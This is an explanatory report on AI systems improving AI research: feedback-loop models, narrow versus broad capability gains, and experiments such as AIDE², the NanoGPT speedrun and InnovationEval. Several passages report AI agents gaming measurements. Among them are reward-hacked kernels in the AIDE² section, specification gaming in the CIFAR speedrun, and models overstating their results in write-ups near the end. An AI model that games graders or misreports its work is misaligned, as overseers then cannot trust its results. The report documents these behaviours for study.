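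A laboratory could get a better answer by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. In Burtsev's model, gains in AI research ability amplify over successive development cycles if this number exceeds 1:

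recursive gain × share of the gain that survives ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The recursive gain is the most that an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity. Only part of it survives, because some of what AI produces fails evaluation or never makes it into the next model. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain is 3, half of it survives at first, and research gets harder at a rate of 2, so the ratio of surviving gain to difficulty starts at 0.75. As AI improves, more of its work survives, and the ratio rises to about 1.06. Rising difficulty then brings it back below 1, well before AI reaches the level Burtsev sets for artificial general intelligence.

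The overall pace of research doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling staff and chips makes improvements arrive faster, but it also uses up the easier ideas faster. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly, and even accelerate by adding resources, while its reproduction number stays below 1. Feedback still matters in this regime. In a scenario where the number never reaches 1, feedback brings superintelligence forward from 96 years away to 74. (The parameters are illustrative and the dates are not forecasts.)

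A laboratory can also pass the threshold without anyone noticing, because an improvement has to go into a new model before it can speed up research. If the reproduction number is 1.05 and a development cycle takes half a year, an extra gain grows by at most 5% per cycle and takes about seven years to double. At a reproduction number of 2, it could double every half-year. Adding researchers or chips cannot push growth past these limits unless it also shortens the cycle.

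*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) puts even more weight on how long each cycle of self-improvement takes. An intelligence explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, is possible only if that time rapidly approaches zero.

In Burtsev's model, laboratories can also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither is self-amplifying alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A calibration based on Anthropic's staff could therefore miss part of the feedback across the industry.

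### The sceptics' arguments

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Much of the gap between these estimates disappears if labour is only a third of research effort, because the loop strength of 0.19 in that example would have to rise about fivefold.

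Naam's main argument is that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace of research takes exponentially more resources. Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument in Interconnects that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. He calls this the "complexity brake", a term he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have some evidence for this. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had cost more research spending than the last.

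The return of about 1 in the calibration already reflects diminishing returns, since it comes from years in which researchers were using up easy ideas. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't prove the sceptics right. Their argument requires the return to be well below 1, or to fall in the future. It might, but a new architecture or training method could also provide more easy ideas, as Burtsev points out.

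Other arguments concern how much research effort better AI adds. Naam argues from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short chunks of research. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) also doubts that huge numbers of agents would bring dramatic gains. Lambert doubts that laboratories can make good use of thousands of agents, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas and a researcher who benefits from three or four agents would struggle to find work for 300. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, by which a job goes only five times faster if AI does 80% of the work instantly and the other 20% takes as long as before.

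Lambert also points to company politics. People will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he doesn't expect them to leave those decisions entirely to AI agents. He considers this a minor but permanent source of friction. Overall, he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Dwarkesh Patel disagrees about how long humans will keep doing the remaining 20%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In passages that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Both fields have answers that a grader can check, and in both it helps to be persistent and able to connect distant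 ideas.

Mathematics is a strong precedent against the claim that AI will always lack research ability, but a weaker reply to the compute bottleneck, because testing a proof doesn't require training a large model. Patel (2026) also accepts some of the sceptics' case in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, saying that models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they are, and rejecting the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

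Naam also argued in September 2026 that progress showed no sign of accelerating, an argument about the whole loop rather than any one term. Later evidence counts against it. In its November investigation, METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. But if Burtsev is right, neither observation shows whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold, because a weak self-amplifying loop can go unnoticed and a loop below the threshold can still speed up research.

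Lambert's remaining objection concerns the last term, how much capability changes with efficiency. Agents are already good at lowering a model's test loss, for example with Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which lets them run training experiments on their own. But a model that predicts text better may not be more useful to people or better at designing the next experiment. The best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures, which Lambert considers a very different skill from optimising one number.

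Cunningham and colleagues can reply that ECI scores have risen at a nearly constant rate with the logarithm of compute, over many orders of magnitude. That is more reassuring about extra compute than about algorithms that agents have tuned to a single target, which may not improve a model as broadly. The baseline condition can't represent this difference because it treats capability as one number, so the economists also built a version with separate narrow and broad capabilities, in which only the narrow ones feed back into research.

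## Narrow gains and broad gains

When a company reports that AI has improved the company's AI systems, any of four things may have happened. A score may have risen without any improvement in ability. Training may have become cheaper while the best model stayed as capable as before. An AI system may have become better only at AI research, or better at a wide range of work.

### Four outcomes

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, provides examples of the first three. In July 2026 METR (2026) described giving AI agents that spring's record, a run of about 86 seconds, and letting them look for improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress. But training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will record gains even if none of the changes helps.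 When METR timed the final algorithms again, they were no faster than the starting point. The scores had risen, but the agents had achieved nothing. (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did find real improvements.)

The contest as a whole shows how training can get faster without producing a better model. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR's (2026) analysis of all 77 records. The latest model predicts text about as well as the first, because the rules require every entry to reach the same loss. The time saved can go toward a better model only if the methods also work at a larger scale. Some do, such as Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights that came out of the speedrun and was used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR expects that tricks that help only small runs won't be used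 in larger ones.

People set most of those records, but four are also credited to an AI agent. Teams built all four agents specifically for machine-learning research and optimisation. One of them, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a fault people had missed for months. Its developers could keep making it better at finding such faults without making it better at drafting contracts. This is an imperfect example of ability rising only at AI research, because the narrowness probably comes from the scaffold, and the language model inside such a system usually has many other skills.

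The best example of a broad gain is the 16-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The index combines many benchmarks, so one skill could not easily have produced the whole rise. However, it is still a gain on benchmarks, most of which have answers that a program can check.

### Two kinds of capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects economic output. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research.

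The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is the baseline one, with narrow capability in place of capability in general:

self-feedback + (response of discovery to narrow capability × response of narrow capability to efficiency) > 1

The left-hand side is the total elasticity, the percentage by which discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability doesn't appear in it, so an AI that could not diagnose a patient or run a business could still satisfy the condition if it were good enough at improving algorithms.

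Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of each efficiency gain reaches it. Call this the pass-through, the percentage rise in broad capability when efficiency rises by 1%. Then

growth of broad capability = pass-through × growth of efficiency

Broad capability accelerates if this product rises as efficiency rises. If the total elasticity is 1.2, a 1% rise in efficiency increases the amount of efficiency researchers add each month by 1.2%. The base is also 1% larger, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 0.2%. In general, for each 1% rise in efficiency, the percentage rise in the growth rate is about the total elasticity minus 1.

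The pass-through may change as well. Its percentage change for each 1% rise in efficiency is the superelasticity. For small changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors, so the growth rate of broad capability rises if

total elasticity + superelasticity > 1

If the pass-through is constant, the superelasticity is zero, and gains in broad capability accelerate whenever algorithmic progress does. If the pass-through is falling, the superelasticity is negative, and gains in broad capability may slow even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

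In an invented example, the total elasticity is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.5, which sum to 0.7. Efficiency therefore accelerates, but broad capability does not. The table also uses invented starting values of 10% a month for efficiency growth and 0.5 for pass-through.

| Efficiency | Monthly growth of efficiency | Pass-through | Monthly growth of broad capability | Broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
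| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.16 | 2.5% | 1.98 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2.46 |

The first tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 18 months and roughly doubles broad capability, while the second takes 12 months and raises it by only 24%.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pass-through might fall because scaling up models in the usual way could be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at other practical work for which data is scarce. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

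Another possible cause appears in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an account of software engineering (SWE) experiments with AI agents by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to this account, a model's judgement in a field comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in that field, and currently doesn't carry over well to other fields. Pretraining also improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI does overall. If a growing share of algorithmic progress came from reinforcement learning on programming, a typical efficiency gain would help less and less with law or medicine.

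By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero when capability is measured by the ECI. They infer this from the index's steady rise with the logarithm of training compute, which is decent evidence about the skills that benchmarks test but weak evidence about other skills.

The stronger the loop, the more negative the superelasticity has to be to keep broad capability from accelerating. At a total elasticity of 1.05, it has to be below −0.05. At 2, it has to be below −1, which means the pass-through more than halves each time efficiency doubles. A loop barely strong enough to sustain itself is therefore the most likely to produce a narrow acceleration. Broad capability can also accelerate while progress in algorithms slows, as it would with a total elasticity of 0.9 and a superelasticity of 0.2.

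### Slower gains or no gains

In the invented case, broad capability more than doubles without ever accelerating. The idea that AI could keep getting better at improving AI while gaining little elsewhere therefore has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, progress in algorithms accelerates while broad capability grows without accelerating. In the strong form, broad capability hardly grows at all.

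The strong form is a much bolder claim than the weak form because it requires a pass-through close to zero, not just one that falls fast enough. At a constant pass-through of 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would raise broad capability tenfold. To keep the rise below 5%, the pass-through would have to be about 0.01.

If the pass-through keeps falling, the weak form will eventually turn into the strong form for all later gains. If the superelasticity in the table stayed at −0.5, for example, broad capability could never exceed about 2.7 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms became. But a steady fall over many orders of magnitude is a strong assumption. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way the fall might reverse. A narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover algorithms that let models learn from very few examples and update their weights while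 in use, which could quickly improve other kinds of work.

Defenders of the strong form also have to explain why the pass-through would be near zero in future when it doesn't seem to have been in the past. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. They could reply that the index leaves out most of the work people are paid for, or that AI-made improvements will be narrower than human-made ones. Either could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

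The weak form has a different problem, because whether progress is "accelerating" depends on the units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Suppose an index starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. Measured by the index's percentage growth, progress slows, from 10% in the first year to 9.1% in the second and 8.3% in the third. If each point instead counts as the same proportional gain, which is how Cunningham and colleagues treat ECI points, the same models show steady progress.

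The choice of scale doesn't affect the strength of the core loop. If a new scale makes capability respond twice as much to efficiency, it also makes discovery respond half as much to capability, and the two effects cancel out. The choice does affect the superelasticity, where there is no such cancellation. Anyone who claims that broad capability isn't accelerating therefore has to defend their choice of scale. This isn't necessary for the claim that broad capability isn't growing at all, because a quantity that stays constant on one scale stays constant on every other.

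Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capability by its economic value, which gives it a natural unit, money. But this definition mixes ability with adoption, so broad capability might appear to stall only because hospitals and law firms were slow to buy the software.

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list research-specific abilities as one reason an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't think the evidence for any of the reasons they list is overwhelming.

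### Growth spurts

AI may also help with only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely and will probably cause growth spurts, which are accelerations that stop at a limit.

Suppose training has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one of them. Let A₁ be the efficiency of the step that AI can't improve and A₂ the efficiency of the step it can. If the costs of the two steps add up, overall efficiency A is given by

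1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Start with both steps at 1, so that each costs one unit of compute and training costs two. A tenfold gain in A₂ cuts the total to 1.1 units, which raises overall efficiency 1.82-fold. A hundredfold gain cuts it to 1.01 units, for a 1.98-fold rise. No gain in A₂ can take the rise past 2, because the other step still costs a full unit. (This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.)

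The acceleration can end long before overall efficiency gets near that limit. Whether it continues depends on how much a 1% gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency. That increase, in percent, equals A₂'s share of the total cost, which starts at a half and falls to a quarter once A₂ has tripled.

In another invented case, self-feedback is 0.4, and the loop through AI has a strength of 5.4 before it is multiplied by that share. For overall efficiency to accelerate, the sum of the two must exceed 1 after subtracting the rate at which the share is falling. That rate is 0.5 at the start and 0.75 once A₂ has tripled:

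- at the start, 0.4 + (5.4 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 2.6
- once A₂ has tripled, 0.4 + (5.4 × 0.25) − 0.75 = 1.0

A loop that began far above the threshold has stopped accelerating, and overall efficiency has risen by only 50%. Efficiency can still rise slowly towards double its original level, but it would accelerate again only if AI started improving the other step or people improved it. If that kept happening, the series of short accelerations might look like one long one.

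A spurt also ends if the algorithm that AI is improving nears its limit. Kernels that start at 50% of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Three successive gains of 20% would take them to 86%, leaving too little room for a fourth. If kernels also accounted for only half the cost of training, even perfect ones would raise overall efficiency just 1.33-fold. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

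Growth spurts are distinct from narrow capability, since a spurt could improve a model at everything while it lasted and a narrow acceleration could go on for years. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet modeled the two together, but they think AI agents might make real progress on benchmarks while remaining weaker at major breakthroughs, such as finding ways for models to learn efficiently in new environments. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making trained models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

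### Useful for AI research, or easy to check?

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division between narrow and broad capability "a strong simplification". An acceleration might instead cover tasks that are easy to verify, which include much of mathematics and coding as well as optimising algorithms. The two boundaries divide up work differently:

| | Useful for AI research | Little use for AI research |
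|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Making a small training run faster | Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one |
| Hard to check | Choosing an architecture for a frontier model | Finding out whether a new diet is healthy |

The hexagon and diet examples come from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and each check takes seconds. The checks should also run in large numbers at once, track quality closely and be able to rank solutions. The hexagon problem meets all these requirements. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but testing it on the general population would take years. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly argues that AI can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get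 a reward.

None of this depends on whether the task is useful for AI research, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely whatever the score measures. Mathematics is the best evidence for this boundary. Most of it is of little direct use in training models, yet AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. The evidence is imperfect, since laboratories may have worked on mathematics partly in the hope that the reasoning would carry over to research. But if the boundary depended on usefulness alone, we would not expect such fast progress in mathematics.

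Much of AI research is hard to check. Redwood Research thinks that most of it needs either expensive tests or good judgement about what to try and how to read the results. METR notes that developers may not know how well a pretraining algorithm works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. Small tests are cheaper, but many methods help more at scale, so an agent that relied on small tests might reject a good design in favour of one that doesn't help in large runs.

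"Easy to verify" should also distinguish tasks the agent can check as it works from tasks only the developer can check. Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. The agents did so well because they could write and run their own tests and fix whatever failed, so they could usually recover from a bad decision. On other tasks, the developer has an answer key for training, but the agent can't check its own work. Redwood Research thinks losing that ability matters more than any further difficulty in checking.

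AI agents can make little progress on a task even when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research gave its agents two huge software projects and a difficult AI research problem, all of them easy to check. On the software, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On the research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly tweaked what was already there, and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because other people had already heavily optimised the research problem, but it suggests that the need for new ideas affects progress separately from how easy the results are to check.

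The boundary can also move because, as Wei points out, an answer key or a good set of tests can make a tedious task easy to check. Skills also transfer between the two kinds of task, though apparently more easily from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments on small language models in which training on ordinary chat prompts, with a learned model as the grader, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. Training with an automatic checker brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts the researchers used.

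Verifiability is the better guide to where AI will improve fastest, provided that the agent can check the results itself and the task doesn't depend on new ideas. It already affects how to interpret evidence that progress is accelerating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most jobs don't consist of such tasks, and agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using an algorithm.

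An improvement still feeds back into the next model only if it is useful for AI research. If AI accelerates mainly on tasks whose results it can check, the gains will be wider than the two-capability model implies, because they will include economically valuable mathematics and software. The feedback may also be weaker than those gains suggest, because AI research depends on judgement and expensive experiments, which would improve more slowly.

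## What self-improving systems have improved so far

If AI improves fastest at work it can check, that pattern should appear in experiments where AI works on AI. Since 2025, researchers have asked agents to rewrite other agents' code, speed up model training, invent methods, and carry out whole research projects. Besides higher scores, it matters whether the gains carry over to tasks outside the experiment and whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

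### Agents that rewrite agents

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit one. In the usual loop, an agent changes a scaffold and runs the new version on a set of test tasks. It keeps the change if the score rises, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. The weights of the underlying language model stay the same.

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so newer systems test the rewrite instead, as Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

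Sakana AI published an early self-improving system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in May 2025. Over 80 rounds, a coding agent rewrote its own code and raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, according to AI Native Playbook's *The Machine*. The system archived earlier versions as well as the best one, since a version with a mediocre score can lead to a better one later.

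Both benchmarks measure programming, which is also what the agent does when it rewrites itself. Srikanth and colleagues point out that systems like this one use software engineering skill as a proxy for skill at improving the agent. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect, because an agent could get much better at fixing bugs without getting better at designing agents.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI targeted research ability more directly with a system called AIDE². According to Noqta (2026), Weco announced it in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works.

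AIDE² consists of an inner agent that does research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner one. For each task, the inner agent receives code and a number to improve. It edits the code repeatedly until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one version. The outer agent reads earlier inner agents' code and grades, then proposes a rewrite. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade than any before it, it becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

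The test tasks involved training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. An inner agent saw only a public score while it worked, but was graded on private data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score would have kept them. Every version had the same budget for each task, so it couldn't raise its grade by using more resources.

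Weco ran AIDE² for eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which survived, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, only two and four rewrites survived.

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent switched between five strategies, including conservative edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly returned to its best solution with a different strategy. It also read a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts allow more attempts.

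The final agent also includes a patch for one task's scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single case failed. Repairing a broken test is better than exploiting it, but the repair may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

The scores on the four held-out benchmarks Weco used, which played no part in choosing the rewrites, are therefore better evidence. Higher scores are better in every row, but each benchmark has its own scale.

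| Held-out benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

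The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so AIDE² did more than fit its own test tasks. Its lead over the human-built agent is less impressive. The two agents are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. The lead on ALE-Bench is clear, but the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent that AIDE² started from, apparently because its two years of human work had gone into other things.

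WeatherBench 2 matters most for judging breadth, because AIDE²'s test tasks had nothing to do with weather or physics. The agents had to improve the code at the core of a physics-based forecasting model. In all three runs, the final agent found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found something comparable at most once. This is only one task, but skill that applied only to AI research would not have helped. The weather task does have the same form as the test tasks, with code to edit and a number to raise, which fits the view that AI improves fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check.

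Weco also measured reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. Agents wrote kernels and saw how fast each one ran in isolation, and Weco then tested the kernels in real training runs. It counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had looked more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half its speedup in real training. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the human-built agent and 32% for the final agent.

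With only 38 cases, those percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the final agent's advantage over the human-built one is only three cases. Under Weco's definition, an agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer apparent speedups. Still, AIDE² never selected for less reward hacking, and a loop that selects for high scores could easily have produced more of it. The drop may be due to an instruction in the final agent's coding prompts, which reminds the model that the score will depend on private data.

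### Did the improved agent get better at improving?

Each successful rewrite in AIDE² became the code that the outer agent edited next, so later rounds built on earlier ones. However, the outer agent, which was Weco's human-built agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, stayed the same for all eight days. The inner agents ran on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. A better inner agent therefore could not speed up the search for the next one. The first two successful rewrites came within six steps, and the other five took another 79. After step 47, the held-out scores rose clearly only on ALE-Bench.

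Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test. It put the inner agent from step 47 in the outer role and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role, in three runs of 50 steps each. If the improved agent were better at improving agents, Weco could promote it to the outer role, let it find a better agent, and repeat.

The improved agent and the human-built one had almost identical average final grades, at 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. That may be a real advantage, but Weco considers three runs too few to tell and says a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive. AIDE² has shown that AI can improve a research agent several times in a row, but not yet that the improved agent is better at improving agents, which would make the process compound.

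According to the summary in Agentic AI's *Harness Self-Evolution*, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to improve scaffolds does not reliably go with either its ability to do the tasks themselves or how much it gains from a better scaffold. If this holds, skill at improving agents could grow while other skills stay the same. But an agent that got better at its tasks would not automatically get better at rewriting agents, which would make recursive self-improvement harder to achieve.

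Rewriting scaffolds probably has a limit too, because the underlying model doesn't change. When Weco gave both scaffolds larger budgets and tried them with stronger models, the results were mixed. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final scaffold scored 1,858, higher than the 1,796 that Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the starting scaffold. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

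A better scaffold may help mostly by letting the model use ability it already has. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from ARC, a reasoning test. The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the older material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. An agent that rewrites scaffolds might well find a fix like that, but it can't repeat the gain by making the same fix again.

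Improvement also slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The Cambridge researchers have developed a method meant to overcome this limit.

### Agents that speed up training

To get a better model rather than a better scaffold, agents have to improve how models are made. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves algorithms by changing programs, scoring them with an automatic evaluator and keeping the best ones. According to Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method.

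Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel in Gemini's training code by 23%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it was improving the training of the models it depends on, but the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. The kernel must therefore have accounted for only about a twentieth of that time, and even an infinitely fast one would have saved only about 5%. With limits of this kind, progress speeds up for a while and then levels off.

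In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent changes the training code of nanochat, a small language model, trains it for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the loss falls. In about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 changes that transferred, and the training time needed to reach GPT-2's quality fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent failed about 97% of the time, which would be impractical if each attempt took weeks on a large cluster instead of minutes.

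The NanoGPT speedrun allows a closer comparison with people because it has a public history of who changed what. METR sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by the depth of each idea, from shallow to breakthrough, and by whether the idea was imported straight from a paper or software library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the speedrun.

Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about a 21-fold speedup, and deep ideas and breakthroughs, including Muon, for only about 1.5-fold. An agent that only applied other people's ideas competently could therefore have made a great deal of progress, at least early on.

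Much of the early speedup came from catching up with published research, a source of progress that shrinks with time. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, algorithmic progress was only about 1.6-fold a year when measured from GPT-2's original training in 2019.

METR rated all four records that credit an AI agent as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because METR says that four recent human records picked at random could easily get the same ratings. Each of the four records crediting an agent also credits a person, and the teams have not disclosed how many attempts failed or how much computing they used.

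### Comparing agents with people on cost

Most reports of AI discoveries omit their cost. An agent that spends a million dollars to find an improvement may be a worse researcher than a person who finds it in a week. METR therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement on a given problem. The agent is the better value only at budgets below the horizon.

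To estimate how much human effort it takes to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved training time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The cost hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors' instincts and tools improved while the remaining ideas got harder to find, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out.

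METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Above those amounts, the agents achieved less than people would with the same budget. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would yield an improvement of about 4%, but Opus 4.8 reached only about 1.5%.

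An agent that beats people on a small budget won't necessarily stay ahead on a larger one, even if it is run several times. METR compares this to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second agent of the same height finds the same branches already bare. People pick more slowly but can reach the higher branches.

The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400; at $1,000, it falls to $120. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR's scaffold kept 32 chips available around the clock. METR left people's computing costs out of the human estimate because they were modest. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR thinks a more economical scaffold would make the agents cheaper but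 probably wouldn't raise the largest speedup the agents could find.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data. But most of the roughly 650 variants GPT-5.5 tried were combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Such changes would make this one small model train faster but be less useful for other models. People more often contributed new designs that could also work in other models.

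These experiments also cover only half of the self-improvement loop. The agents made a small model train faster, but that model was far too weak to help with the next round of research.

Newer systems may do better. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* reports that an automated system from the start-up Recursive beat a human record on a leaderboard that had run for two years, though Amazon supplies the company's computing and has an interest in the claim. In another speedrun, where the task is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy, the LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 is state of the art both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in its rules.

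Agents have also worked on real products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt to handle the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family. That is a much larger job than tuning a speedrun, but Luna is the family's fast, cheap model, so Sol was not building a more capable successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places every model in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

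### Agents that try to invent methods

In a speedrun, the problem and the measure are already set and small changes can produce small gains, whereas inventing a method requires a larger step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that asks agents to match an advance from a recent paper they have not seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

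The agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO brings, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about SDPO. Because of that prior knowledge, their results are little evidence of an ability to invent such a method.

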